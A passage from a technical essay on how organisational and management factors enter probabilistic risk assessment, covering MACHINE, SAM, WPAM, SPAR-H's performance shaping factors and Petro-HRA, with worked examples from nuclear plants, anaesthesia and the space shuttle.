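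If such a pump fails on 0.004 of demands, the inherent part is 0.001 and the organisational part is 0.003. Adding another 0.003 for management gives 0.007, which is wrong for the average plant. It would be right for a plant where organisational failures are twice as common as average (0.001 + 2 × 0.003 = 0.007), and where they are half as common the figure would be 0.0025. The reply about double counting is therefore correct for the average plant, but it gives no reason to use 0.004 at every plant.

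Analysts often address this by using each plant's own records, but these accumulate slowly. If the pump is tested monthly for five years, it faces 60 demands. The probability that it meets all of them is 79% at the average plant and 66% at the plant with twice the organisational failures. A clean record is therefore only weak evidence of good management. Pooling records from several pumps helps, provided that the organisation has not changed in the meantime.

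Records don't help with a kind of failure that has not happened yet. In the spring of 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve and the disobeyed procedure, found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten about 70 pounds of steel out of the lid of the reactor vessel. In places, only the inner lining, about an eighth of an inch of stainless steel, was holding back the reactor's pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years. Rust and boric acid had clogged air filters and stuck to the lid, but nobody had connected these signs. Late in 2001, the NRC was preparing to order the plant to shut by December for a full inspection, but the owner persuaded it to wait until mid-February.

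The owner's investigators named an inadequate focus on nuclear safety as the first root cause, and noted that bonuses for senior staff rewarded production more than safety. A PRA based on industry averages would have given Davis-Besse the same chance of a large leak that winter as better-run plants, so the reply fails for the plant where the answer matters most. A model of management might not have done better, though. Nobody knows how an outside assessor would have rated the plant in 2001, and Davis-Besse was chosen as an example in hindsight, because of what the inspectors found.

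The average also fails when one organisation causes several failures at once. Ghosh and Apostolakis cite a 1999 case in which all four emergency diesel generators at a reactor running at full power were out of action because a switch was in the wrong position on each. A technician following one wrong instruction four times is far more likely than four separate slips. PRAs allow for common cause failures among identical machines, but typically not among different ones. In another event, a weakness in how the plant set its priorities led to the failure of both a boiler and a steam valve.

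### MACHINE: from company policy to an error probability

In 1992 David Embrey, a British specialist in human reliability, published the Model of Accident Causation using Hierarchical Influence Network (MACHINE), which links company policy to accidents. Ghosh and Apostolakis describe it as a method for major rail accidents. The network's first level contains the direct causes of an accident, which are human errors, equipment failures and outside events. The next level up contains working conditions, such as training, procedures and supervision, and the level above that contains the policies that shape those conditions, such as how a company learns from its own mishaps. MACHINE works in much the same way as a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows in which each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that influence it.

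Experts supply all the numbers. They judge how strongly the evidence suggests that a policy is good or poor, how likely good training is under each kind of policy, and how likely the error is under each combination of conditions. The accident at Clapham Junction in London in December 1988 resulted from the kind of error the network has to model. Thirty-five people died after a technician rewiring a signal left an old wire in place. The inquiry found that he had worked almost without days off and that nobody had made the independent check of the wiring.

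In an illustrative example, assessors visit a railway and put a weight of 0.3 on its feedback from past incidents being good and 0.7 on its being poor. Feedback affects training and procedures, which together affect the chance that a technician makes a dangerous wiring error on a given job.

| Training | Procedures | Chance if feedback is good | Chance if feedback is poor | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
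| Good | Good | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| Good | Poor | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.003 |
| Poor | Good | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.005 |
| Poor | Poor | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

Multiplying each chance by its error probability and adding up the column gives 0.0023 with good feedback and 0.0116 with poor feedback. The railway's figure is 0.3 × 0.0023 + 0.7 × 0.0116, or about 0.0088. In this model, reliable feedback from incidents would cut the error rate by about three quarters, even though such a policy does not deal directly with wiring or technicians. Training and procedures tend to be bad together because both depend on feedback, and the network accounts for this dependence without a separate correction.

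The rating of the policy matters less than it seems to. If a second team of assessors put the weight on good feedback at 0.5, the result would drop only from 0.0088 to 0.0070. But almost four fifths of the 0.0088 comes from the bottom row, where everything is poor, and so depends on a single expert judgement of 0.02 about conditions that few of the experts may have seen. The tables also grow quickly, so an error that depends on six two-valued conditions needs 64 probabilities, and no panel can give 64 distinct judgements with much care. People cited MACHINE but seldom used it.

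### System-Action-Management: working back from the accident

Paté-Cornell's System-Action-Management (SAM) approach works in the opposite order. The analyst first models how the physical system fails, then identifies the operator actions that change the probability of failure, and only then asks which management decisions affect the operators. Paté-Cornell and Murphy (1996), in *Human and management factors in probabilistic risk analysis*, drew lessons from three studies, one of them on Piper Alpha. In the oil tanker example that the National Academies use, a ship loses propulsion, drifts and runs aground. Tight budgets and schedules can lead to poor maintenance, which makes the engine more likely to stop. Personnel management affects the crew's skill, and therefore the chance that they control the drift.

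Starting from the system keeps the analysis manageable, because a management practice enters the model only if it changes a probability that matters. It also leads SAM analysts to rate particular decisions, such as a limit on working hours, whereas Embrey's assessors rated a whole policy as good or poor.

The clearest application is to anaesthesia. Paté-Cornell, Murphy and colleagues (1996), in *Patient risk in anesthesia*, studied healthy patients in modern hospitals, for whom the chance of death or severe brain damage from the anaesthetic was about 1 in 10,000. An accident begins with an initiating event, such as the breathing tube coming loose. If IE_i is an initiating event, SA_j a state of the anaesthetist (tired, say, or short of training), O_k a management policy and AA an anaesthesia accident, then:

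p(AA | O_k) = Σ_i Σ_j p(SA_j | O_k) × p(IE_i | SA_j) × p(AA | IE_i, SA_j)

In the first factor, the policy changes how often patients get an anaesthetist in each state. The state then changes how often something goes wrong and how often the anaesthetist fails to put it right. The policy appears in no other factor, so the model can credit management for changes in the anaesthetists but not for better equipment. Paté-Cornell and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly fit anaesthetist may also make poor decisions because the hospital wants to get through its operating list, but they leave that effect implicit.

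A simplified version has two states, with these illustrative figures:

| | Fit anaesthetist | Impaired anaesthetist |
|---|---|---|
| Share of operations | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of an initiating event | 0.002 | 0.0037 |
| Probability of an accident after one | 0.035 | 0.1 |
| Accident probability per operation | 0.00007 | 0.00037 |

The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.00007 + 0.1 × 0.00037 = 0.0001, the observed rate of 1 in 10,000. A policy that halves the share of operations with an impaired anaesthetist cuts this risk by 15%, to 0.000085. The analysts divide the observed accident rate among the states and then ask how a policy would change the share of operations in each state. This answers the objection about double counting, because the effect of management is already included in the observed rate, not added to it.

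Paté-Cornell and colleagues estimated the probabilities of initiating events from reports that Australian anaesthetists had filed voluntarily. The first 1,000 reports included 80 loose breathing tubes. Experts judged that anaesthetists reported only about one in ten such events, which gave a corrected probability of 0.00072 per operation. The probabilities for all seven kinds of initiating event add up to about 0.0021, so roughly one event in 20 must end in an accident to match the observed accident rate.

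No statistics existed for what happens between the event and the outcome, so the analysts simulated it in steps of five seconds. In the model, the patient passes from healthy through lack of oxygen to cardiac arrest, then brain damage or death, unless treatment comes in time. The anaesthetist may notice the missing airway pressure, the lack of oxygen or the arrest, and then act. Experts estimated the average time for each change. An average of two minutes, which is 24 steps, becomes a chance of 1 in 24 at each step. For a loose tube, the model has 32 combinations of patient and anaesthetist states, and the analysts ran it until every case had ended in recovery or permanent harm. They then compared the total with the accident statistics and went back to the experts if it did not fit.

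Paté-Cornell reports that periodic recertification of anaesthetists would cut the risk by 23 to 29%, one day a year on a simulator by 16%, closer supervision of trainees by 14%, and limits on working hours by 6%. Drug and alcohol abuse, which had worried hospitals most and prompted the study, contributed little to the risk. Ordinary lapses of attention and gaps in competence among regular staff mattered more because they were much more common.

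That ranking is useful and probably fairly robust, since it depends mainly on how common each problem is. The percentages are less certain because they come from experts' estimates of how far each policy would change the anaesthetists, and the figure for simulators assumes that the training works. Nobody introduced the policies in some hospitals and not others to see whether accidents fell by 16%. Checking the model against the overall accident rate cannot confirm the percentages either. If anaesthetists had reported one event in five instead of one in ten, the initiating events would be half as common, and the experts could restore the same total by making each one twice as deadly.

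### The Work Process Analysis Model: cut sets that share a routine

MACHINE and SAM follow influences down to particular errors, whereas Apostolakis and his colleagues started from the finished PRA and looked for basic events that it treated as independent although the same routine produced them. *The work process analysis model (WPAM)* (Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis, 1994) uses the fact that a nuclear plant is unusually regimented, with most work following a standard sequence. A maintenance job, for example, goes through prioritising, planning, scheduling, execution, return to normal and documentation. Careless planning can therefore affect a pump, a valve and a sensor that have nothing else in common.

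The method has two stages. In the first the analysts study each work process and decide which organisational factors matter to which task, for example communication, technical knowledge or the setting of priorities. In the second they go through the PRA's minimal cut sets and give each basic event four labels:

- the work process it comes from
- the kind of failure, such as equipment not restored after a test, a wrongly calibrated instrument, or a failure to start on demand
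- the unit responsible, which is operations, mechanical maintenance, electrical maintenance, or instrumentation and control
- the system and component

The analysts then score how closely two events match on each label. The score for the work process is 1 if the events share a work process and 0 otherwise. The score for the kind of failure is 1 for two human actions of a similar kind, 0.5 for two human actions of different kinds, 0.1 for one human action and one equipment fault or for two similar equipment faults, and 0.01 for two different equipment faults. These scores are the analysts' assumptions.

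For a cut set with two basic events, the frequency becomes

f = f_IE × p₁ × p₂|₁

where f_IE is the frequency of the initiating event and p₂|₁ is the probability of the second failure given the first. This has the same form as the dependence correction in THERP. The difference is that THERP deals with one person or crew missing two steps in a row, while Davoudian and colleagues apply the correction to people in different departments who may never meet.

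The conditional probability comes from an older technique called the Success Likelihood Index. Experts give each organisational factor a weight, according to how much it matters for the kind of failure, and assessors rate the plant on each factor. The index is the sum of the weights times the ratings, and a logarithmic formula turns it into a probability:

log₁₀ p = a × index + b

The analyst calculates a and b from two cases whose probabilities are known. For example, suppose the worst possible plant, with an index of 0, has a failure probability of 0.1, and the best, with an index of 1, has a failure probability of 0.001. Then a is −2 and b is −1. If priority setting has a weight of 0.5 and a rating of 0.3, communication has 0.3 and 0.6, and technical knowledge has 0.2 and 0.7, the index is 0.15 + 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.47, and the failure probability is about 0.011.

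In a case study with preliminary estimates, allowing for shared organisational causes doubled the plant's calculated core damage frequency. Particular cut sets can rise by much more than the total. For example, if cut sets with a shared work process made up a tenth of the original total and the correction raised them elevenfold, the new total would be 0.9 + 1.1 = 2 times the old one. The plant's managers would learn from these larger increases which routines to fix. Davoudian and colleagues also used sensitivity analyses to explore how much organisational improvements would lower the risk.

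A factor of two is less impressive as a measure of how much the organisation matters. It is well inside the uncertainty of most PRA results, and it depends on the correlations and weights that the analysts chose. A sceptic could conclude that leaving the organisation out does little harm. The case study is not enough to refute this, but it covered only one plant, and the argument about averages suggests that the harm would be largest where the ratings are worst.

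### Why none of them became routine

More than a decade after MACHINE, Ghosh and Apostolakis found no consensus on how to put organisational factors into PRA, or even on whether anyone could do it successfully. A European project had linked a site's management to the events that start accidents and tried the method at a hazardous installation. Anderson, in *European State-of-the-Art Research*, judged the exercise a considerable success. Such trials show that assessors can apply a method in practice, but checking whether its numbers are right would require comparing ratings at many plants with failures in later years.

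The data for such a comparison hardly existed. Plants recorded that a pump had failed but seldom recorded which planning meeting had led to the failure. Researchers working for EPRI built a model of how a plant's programmes affect its risk, but could not test it properly because plants did not collect the necessary data. Apostolakis and his students tried to fill the gap with a database in which an investigator traces each equipment failure to a programme, a work process, a task, an unsafe act and finally an organisational factor. The database would show how often poor communication contributes to a failure, but not how often communication is poor and nothing fails. An analyst needs both to estimate how likely a failure is when communication is poor.

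Paté-Cornell's *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* describes a SAM-like study of the space shuttle's heat-resistant tiles that she and a student, Paul Fischbeck, delivered to NASA in 1990. They estimated that the tiles would destroy a shuttle about once in 1,000 flights, and that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of that risk, which makes a tile in the critical group on average about 32 times as dangerous as one outside it. They also looked at the technicians who glued the tiles on. These technicians earned less than other trades, so experienced ones left. They were also under pressure to finish before the next flight, and at least one spat in the glue to make it set faster, which may have weakened the bond.

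NASA raised the technicians' pay and used the map of critical tiles to decide where to inspect. But one reviewer rejected the study because it did not rest on "data", meaning missions lost because of tiles, and there had been none. A contractor later redid the estimate using the number of tiles that had come off in flight instead of the number inspectors had found badly glued. Only one had come off in 68 flights, so the estimated risk dropped to 1 in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, the estimate went back to about 1 in 1,000. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and on 1 February the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth. The 1990 study had identified the risk of foam from the tank hitting the tiles, though it had generally not covered the carbon panels on the wing's edge, where the foam seems to have struck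 first.

Ratings of an organisation depend on who makes them. In the illustration of the index above, two assessors who differ by 0.2 on every factor get probabilities that differ by a factor of 2.5. When both events in a cut set depend on the same ratings, the cut set's probability differs by a factor of more than 6. Two assessors could plausibly differ by 0.2 if one interviewed the managers and the other spent the week with the night shift. Even a perfect rating goes out of date as managers leave, owners cut budgets, and vigilance rises after an incident and then fades. Equipment also ages, but usually more slowly, and engineers have tests for it.

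Regulators could also deal with management by inspecting it. After the discovery at Davis-Besse, the NRC refused to let the plant restart until the owner had shown that its organisation and its programme for correcting problems were adequate. The NRC's routine oversight of all plants already covered how they handled known problems and whether workers felt free to raise safety concerns. The IAEA sent teams of foreign experts to review operations and safety culture at plants that asked for them. None of this required estimating how a poor safety culture affects a pump's failure rate. Such an estimate would also have been harder to defend, since an owner would have had good reason to dispute an assessor's rating that doubled the plant's official risk.

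Ghosh and Apostolakis thought this division of labour reasonable if organisational effects prove impossible to quantify. They worried more that the effects might be both large and unquantifiable, in which case a PRA could rank a plant's problems in the wrong order, but they could not say whether this was so. *A Discourse on the Incorporation of Organizational Factors into Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Pence and Mohaghegh, 2020) still lists as open questions how much organisations contribute to accidents and how much a PRA would gain from including them explicitly. Researchers have tried to answer both with later models. In the meantime, SPAR-H, the NRC's simplified method for human errors, gave analysts one place to enter an organisational judgement, a multiplier for work processes that changes the HEP but not the pump's failure rate.

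## SPAR-H and how it scores work processes, 1994 to 2014

THERP requires a plant visit, a detailed breakdown of the task and a separate event tree for each human failure. A plant's owner can do this work for its own PRA, but the NRC's staff had to assess incidents and inspection findings at more than a hundred reactors and needed a form they could fill in at a desk. In the Accident Sequence Precursor Program, for example, they look for incidents that could have led to core damage if something else had also gone wrong, and estimate how likely core damage was.

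In 1994 the NRC and the national laboratory in Idaho developed a worksheet method for this programme. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 2005) reports that field tests led to a revision in 1999 and a new name, SPAR-H. SPAR stands for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk, the NRC's plant risk models, and H for human reliability. By then NRC staff were also using the method to decide how serious an inspection finding was. An update in 2003 covered reactors shut down or running at low power, and the 2005 report (NUREG/CR-6883) set out the version that most analysts now mean by SPAR-H.

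Users still had questions about how to apply SPAR-H. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) wrote *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* to answer them for the NRC's risk analysts, and changed the method in places. The guidance assumes that the human failure event is already in the risk model, because SPAR-H only supplies its probability. SPAR-H does not help analysts identify events they have not thought of, such as the technician's forgotten switch.

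### Diagnosis and action

The analyst first decides whether the event involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from making sense of conflicting instruments to simply deciding to act, and has a nominal human error probability (HEP) of 0.01. Action covers carrying out the decision and has a nominal HEP of 0.001. Whaley and colleagues trace the 0.001 to error rates for simple acts such as pressing a button or turning a dial.

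If an event involves both diagnosis and action, the analyst adds the two HEPs, which gives 0.011 under ordinary conditions. An analyst who classes the same event as pure action gets 0.001, one eleventh as much. Whaley and colleagues therefore include both parts by default. They accept leaving out the diagnosis only if the risk model already includes it as a separate event.

### The eight multipliers

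The analyst then rates eight PSFs. Each rating has a fixed multiplier, and 1 means that the factor makes no difference. The 2005 worksheets for a reactor at power have these values:

| PSF | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | inadequate: certain failure; barely adequate 10; nominal 1; extra 0.1; expansive 0.01 | same multipliers, but "extra" means at least 5 times the time required and "expansive" at least 50 times |
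| Stress | extreme 5; high 2; nominal 1 | same |
| Complexity | high 5; moderate 2; nominal 1; obvious diagnosis 0.1 | high 5; moderate 2; nominal 1 |
| Experience and training | low 10; nominal 1; high 0.5 | low 3; nominal 1; high 0.5 |
| Procedures | not available 50; incomplete 20; poor 5; nominal 1; diagnostic or symptom-oriented 0.5 | not available 50; incomplete 20; poor 5; nominal 1 |
| Ergonomics (displays and controls) | missing or misleading 50; poor 10; nominal 1; good 0.5 | same |
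| Fitness for duty | unfit: certain failure; degraded 5; nominal 1 | same |
| Work processes | poor 2; nominal 1; good 0.8 | poor 5; nominal 1; good 0.5 |

The ratings compare the crew's situation with a reasonable standard. Time is "nominal" if the crew has a little more than it needs. Training is "low" if it amounts to less than about six months, but Whaley and colleagues would not apply that limit rigidly, because five months of good training may prepare an operator better than occasional sessions over several years. Symptom-oriented procedures let a crew keep the reactor safe without working out exactly what has gone wrong. Most modern control rooms have them, but Whaley and colleagues warn analysts not to give credit for them automatically. They describe that credit as a tenfold reduction in the HEP, although the worksheet's multiplier of 0.5 only halves it.

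Available time has the widest range, and a small change in the estimate can move the rating from one level to the next. For a diagnosis, "extra" time means up to twice the nominal time and more than 30 minutes. Suppose a crew has 40 minutes, and an average crew would need 18 minutes for the diagnosis. If the action takes 8 minutes, 32 are left for the diagnosis, so the time is "extra" and the HEP is 0.001. If the action takes 12 minutes, 28 are left, so the time is "nominal" and the HEP is 0.01. Nobody can estimate how long a crew's actions will take in an accident to within four minutes, so Whaley and colleagues warn against overly precise estimates. They also allow no credit for extra time unless the analyst has separately estimated how long the diagnosis takes.

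A factor gets a rating other than nominal only if the analyst has enough information to judge it and believes it drives performance in this event. Missing procedures, for example, do not affect the rating if the crew would not have needed them. If there is too little information, the analyst marks the factor "insufficient information", which has a multiplier of 1, the same as nominal.

That last rule tends to make the HEP too low, because most of the bad ratings have multipliers much further from 1 than those of the good ratings. If an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the procedures are incomplete and a 90% chance that they are adequate, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9, so entering 1 makes the HEP almost three times too low on average.

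### When the product exceeds one

The HEP is the nominal HEP times all eight multipliers. Suppose a crew has to recognise that a relief valve has stuck open. Time is barely adequate (10), several other things have failed at once, which makes the diagnosis highly complex (5), and the procedure is ambiguous (5). The other five factors are nominal (1). The nominal HEP for diagnosis is 0.01, so the HEP is 0.01 × 10 × 5 × 5 = 2.5, which cannot be a probability because it is greater than 1.

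For such cases SPAR-H has a correction, in which N is the nominal HEP and P the combined multiplier:

HEP = N × P ÷ (N × (P − 1) + 1)

In this case the formula gives 2.5 ÷ (0.01 × 249 + 1) = 2.5 ÷ 3.49 = 0.716, so the crew fails about seven times in ten.

The formula applies the multipliers to the odds of failure instead of the probability. A nominal HEP of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 250 gives odds of 250 to 99, which is a probability of 250 ÷ 349, again 0.716. Because odds have no upper limit, the probability stays below one however large the multiplier is.

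If only the ambiguous procedure affects the action, which is closing a second valve in the same line, the action's HEP is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005. Adding this to the diagnosis HEP of 0.716 gives 0.721, but because one of the two is large, the analyst should subtract their product. The final HEP is 0.716 + 0.005 − 0.0036, or about 0.718.

The 2005 report requires the correction when three or more PSFs are negative, meaning worse than nominal. Whaley and colleagues apply it when the uncorrected HEP would exceed one. Under either rule, a worse situation can get a lower HEP. For example, a diagnosis with barely adequate time (multiplier 10) and poor displays (10) has only two negative factors, so the 2005 rule leaves the HEP uncorrected at 0.01 × 100 = 1, certain failure. If the crew is also under high stress (2), there are three negative factors, so the correction applies and the HEP falls to 0.67.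 Under the later rule, a combined multiplier of 80 gives an uncorrected HEP of 0.8, while one of 200 gives a corrected HEP of 0.67.

Using the odds formula every time would remove the jump. It would hardly change small HEPs, but some mid-range ones would fall noticeably. For example, barely adequate time and high complexity together would give an HEP of 0.34 instead of 0.5.

### Dependence, the minimum and the uncertainty

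When two human failures appear in the same cut set, SPAR-H uses THERP's five levels of dependence and their formulas, and adds a table for choosing a level. The level depends on whether the same crew is involved, whether the failures are close in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether the crew gets new cues in between. If the same crew acts in the same place at nearly the same time, the table gives complete dependence.

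Whaley and colleagues largely abandoned this way of choosing. THERP's dependence concerns steps within a task, such as turning two neighbouring switches, and they agree that dependence is normal there. But a human failure event is usually a whole task, and they argue that two such events are dependent only if the same mistaken picture of the situation lies behind both. That might happen because the crew is missing feedback, getting misleading feedback or refusing to believe its instruments. They therefore treat dependence as an exception that the analyst has to justify, and they allow departures from the table in either direction.

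For two failures with an HEP of 0.01 each, the table can give a joint probability of 0.01, while independence gives 0.0001. The newer advice can therefore cut an estimated accident frequency a hundredfold. Whaley and colleagues are probably right that sharing a control room does not make two tasks fail together, but they argue from psychology, not from counts of how often crews fail twice. They also point out that a cut set lists only failures. A crew may have done something right between the two, which suggests that it understood the situation, and the analyst has to go back to the event tree to see this.

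The 2005 table sets at least moderate dependence for the third error in a sequence and at least high dependence for the fourth. Analysts had been applying this rule to any cut set with three or four human failures. Whaley and colleagues also correct this, limiting the rule to cases where a checker is standing beside the operator.

SPAR-H also sets a suggested minimum of 0.00001 for a single HEP. Whaley and colleagues justify it by saying that heart attacks kill men in their forties at a rate of about one in a million per hour, so an operator with that chance of dying cannot have an HEP of one in a million. At such low levels, unlikely causes that the analyst has ignored become as important as the error under study. Having plenty of time does not remove the problem, since the crew at Three Mile Island had hours and still made errors. An action's nominal HEP of 0.001, multiplied by 0.01 for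 expansive time, is already at the minimum of 0.00001, so good training, displays and work processes can't lower it.

Gertman and colleagues represent uncertainty in the HEP with a beta distribution, which cannot go above one. Its mean is the HEP, and its shape adds as little other information as possible. The parameter α is roughly 0.5 for small HEPs, and β = α × (1 − HEP) ÷ HEP. With an HEP of 0.01 and α at 0.5, β is 49.5. The 5th percentile is then about 0.00004, the median 0.0046 and the 95th percentile 0.038, so the error factor is about 8. Every task with an HEP of 0.01 gets this same spread, whether crews have practised it often or never seen it. The distribution is a reasonable default for an analyst who knows only the mean, but it cannot show which HEPs deserve more study.

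### What "work processes" covers

Whaley and colleagues call work processes a "catch-all" factor, which includes safety culture, management support and policies, work planning, communication, supervision and crew dynamics. Their examples of poor work processes include a shift handover that leaves out ongoing maintenance, a supervisor who gets absorbed in details and stops leading the control room, conflict between engineers and operators, retaliation against staff who raise concerns, and failure to fix known problems. A plant's poor relations with the regulator can also count.

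So nearly everything that the accident inquiries found at Davis-Besse, Piper Alpha and NASA would fall under one rating with three levels. The rating has the smallest effect of the eight on a diagnosis, as the range of HEPs shows when every other factor is nominal:

| PSF | Diagnosis HEP at best rating | At worst rating short of certain failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
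| Procedures | 0.005 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Ergonomics | 0.005 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Complexity | 0.001 | 0.05 | 50 |
| Experience and training | 0.005 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Stress | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Fitness for duty | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Work processes | 0.008 | 0.02 | 2.5 |

Work processes affect actions more than diagnoses. The HEP for an action rises from 0.0005 with good work processes to 0.005 with poor ones. For an event that involves both diagnosis and action, the total rises from 0.0085 to 0.025, a factor of about three. The relative effect is much smaller when conditions are already bad. In the stuck valve example, good work processes would lower the diagnosis HEP from 0.72 to 0.67 and poor ones would raise it to 0.83.

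In the simple plant where an operator backs up an automatic shutdown, rating the operator's diagnosis "poor" on work processes doubles the accident frequency, from one to two per million years. Leaving the automatic system switched off after one service in a hundred raises it to eleven per million years. Bad management probably makes that mistake more likely too, but the operator's rating does not change its probability in the model.

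A factor of two can still matter to a plant's owner. The NRC assigns inspection findings a colour according to how much they raise the core damage frequency. A finding is green if the increase is below one in a million per year. Above that it is white, yellow or red and brings extra inspections. If a finding raises the frequency by 0.8 in a million per year with nominal work processes, and the increase depends entirely on one diagnosis, a "poor" rating doubles it to 1.6 in a million and changes the finding from green to white.

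### Why the rating usually stays at nominal

The rules for rating a PSF push analysts towards nominal, most strongly for work processes. Under Whaley and colleagues' advice, a crew that communicates well rates "good" only if its communication clearly helped, for example by speeding up the diagnosis. Retaliation against maintenance staff counts only if it affected the particular control room or maintenance action that the analyst is studying.

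The quality of work processes is easier to establish after an incident than before one. An investigator can interview the crew and find out that the day shift never mentioned a valve at handover. An analyst estimating how a crew would respond to a hypothetical accident has no handover to examine. The analyst may be working at the NRC with a standard model, and general impressions of the plant are not enough to support a rating. "Nominal" or "insufficient information" is then the correct entry. It is also the easiest to defend, because the analyst has to list the reasons for any other rating on the worksheet.

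The rule is useful because it stops analysts from marking down every action at a plant with a bad reputation, which would count the reputation many times over, whether or not it affected what the crews did. But under the rule, a rating of 1 can mean that work processes are average, that they are irrelevant to the task, or that nobody knows, and a reader of the completed analysis cannot tell which.

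Much of the organisation's influence enters the score through factors other than work processes. Suppose a company cuts simulator sessions and runs its crews on constant overtime. The analyst rates training "low" (10) and fitness for duty "degraded" (5), and the diagnosis HEP rises from 0.01 to 0.5. Management has caused a fiftyfold increase, yet work processes can stay at nominal, because Whaley and colleagues want a second factor rated negatively only if it is a driver in its own right, not a side effect of another. The 0.008 to 0.02 range therefore measures only the effect of the work-processes rating, which may be much smaller than the full effect of management.

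The SPAR-H worksheet does not link overtime policy to the fitness rating, so an analyst who wants to know how much a new policy would reduce risk has to guess how it would change the rating and enter the new rating by hand. MACHINE and SAM were attempts to model this link.

### Overlapping factors

Critics of SPAR-H often point out that its eight factors affect one another. A shortage of time causes stress, for example, and weak training makes a task more complex. Multiplying the ratings treats the factors as independent, so the same problem can be counted two or three times.

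Suppose a crew has five minutes to deal with a confusing accident. An analyst who blames the time alone gets an HEP of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. One who also counts high complexity (5) and extreme stress (5) gets 0.716 after the correction. Whaley and colleagues reply that the analyst should give a negative rating only to the main driver and leave its side effects at nominal. If the main driver is the five minutes, the HEP is 0.1. If it is the complexity created by multiple faults and misleading readings, the HEP is 0.05. This prevents the worst double counting, but the analyst's choice of main driver can still change the HEP by a factor of two, and deciding whether to count one problem or three can change it by a factor of seven.

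Overlap also makes it harder to measure the multipliers. Suppose a shortage of time multiplies errors by 10 and stress doubles them, but the two always occur together in the available records. A researcher who compares stressed crews with calm ones will then find a multiplier of 20 for stress. Combining that 20 with the 10 for time gives 200, when the true figure is 20. Seventeen years after the 2005 report, *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers* (Takao, Takeda and Kitada, 2022) examined how correlation between SPAR-H's factors affects the multipliers.

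### Crews as teams

Crews run nuclear control rooms, and a good crew catches many of its members' mistakes. SPAR-H has no separate factor for teamwork, which it includes in work processes along with company policy and the way the plant deals with known problems. If some of these are good and others bad, Whaley and colleagues advise the analyst to rate the dominant one, and say that the bad ones may take precedence. An excellent crew at a badly run plant can therefore get the same "poor" rating as a quarrelsome crew at a well-run plant, although the two cases need different remedies, and the HEP does not distinguish between them.

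Other parts of SPAR-H do deal with teams. The time required for a diagnosis should include discussion within the crew and getting any permission it needs. The dependence table distinguishes actions by the same crew from actions by different crews, and the rule for checkers allows for colleagues who trust each other too much. These provisions cover how long a team takes and whether one error makes another more likely. SPAR-H estimates how much more reliable a well-drilled crew is than a poor one only through a multiplier, which runs from 0.8 to 2 for a diagnosis.

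### Where the multipliers came from

By 2007, two years after the NRC published SPAR-H, regulators and industry were using the method widely, but its documentation did not clearly explain where the multipliers came from. Boring and Blackman, both at the Idaho laboratory, acknowledged this gap in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (2007) and traced most of the multipliers to THERP.

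SPAR-H's numbers have a basis in THERP, so they were not invented, but most of THERP's own figures were extrapolations or judgement rather than measurements. Because of this shared basis, SPAR-H adds no independent support when it agrees with THERP. The basis is probably weakest for work processes, for which the THERP handbook had few tables.

The case for SPAR-H is mostly practical. Two analysts who use the same fixed multipliers can see where they disagree, which is harder when each estimates a probability from experience. The NRC also uses many of the results to separate trivial findings from serious ones, and a rough HEP is enough for that. Neither argument is evidence that "poor" should have a multiplier of 2 rather than 10, and researchers had to test crews in simulators to begin checking the method's numbers.

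### Petro-HRA

The most thorough revision of the factors came from Norway, where offshore oil companies needed human error probabilities for their risk analyses. Researchers at the Institute for Energy Technology adapted SPAR-H for the petroleum industry with Norwegian research partners, the Idaho laboratory and the oil company Statoil, now Equinor. They started by reviewing SPAR-H's definitions, levels and multipliers in the early 2010s and published the resulting guideline, Petro-HRA, in 2017.

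Petro-HRA drops the division between diagnosis and action, and every task starts from a nominal HEP of 0.01. Analysts can therefore no longer get a figure ten times lower by classing a task as pure action, though 0.01 may be pessimistic for a task as simple as pressing a button. Petro-HRA also has nine factors instead of eight. It removes fitness for duty, gives the physical working environment its own factor, and splits work processes into two factors, one for teamwork and one for attitudes to safety, work and management support.

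The split addresses the complaint about teams, since an analyst can now rate a good crew separately from the badly run installation it works at. It also gives the organisation far more weight. The worst rating for attitudes and management support multiplies the HEP by 50, which raises a nominal HEP of 0.01 to 0.5. In SPAR-H, poor work processes raise the HEP for a diagnosis only to 0.02. In the simple plant with the automatic shutdown, there would be an average of one accident every 20,000 years instead of one every 500,000.

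The developers chose the new multipliers by expert judgement, after reviewing research on each factor and considering how present-day control rooms work. Overlap remains a problem because poor management support and poor training still tend to occur together, and the larger multiplier increases the error from double counting. The worst ratings also describe an organisation that fails to put safety first when it should, and few companies would pay for an analysis that concludes this about them. Neither the SPAR-H developers nor the Petro-HRA developers had the data to determine whether such an organisation doubles its crews' errors or multiplies them by 50.

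## Testing the methods against simulator crews, 2006 to 2016

A simulator can supply some of the data that the developers of SPAR-H and Petro-HRA lacked. Analysts predict how often crews will fail at a task, licensed crews attempt it in a simulated accident, and researchers compare the predictions with the results. The first major test of this kind for accidents modelled in a PRA ran in phases from 2007 to 2011 on the research simulator of the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) gives the results.

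### Fourteen crews at Halden

The 14 crews came from one plant with two reactors. Each crew faced two kinds of accident, each in an easy and a hard version. In a steam generator tube rupture, reactor water leaks into the steam side of the plant, and the crew has to find the damaged generator, isolate it, and then cool and depressurise the reactor. In a loss of feedwater, the steam generators that carry heat away from the reactor start to boil dry. If the crew cannot restore the water, it has to "bleed and feed" by opening relief valves on the reactor and pumping in fresh water. In the hard versions, some instrument readings were misleading or missing.

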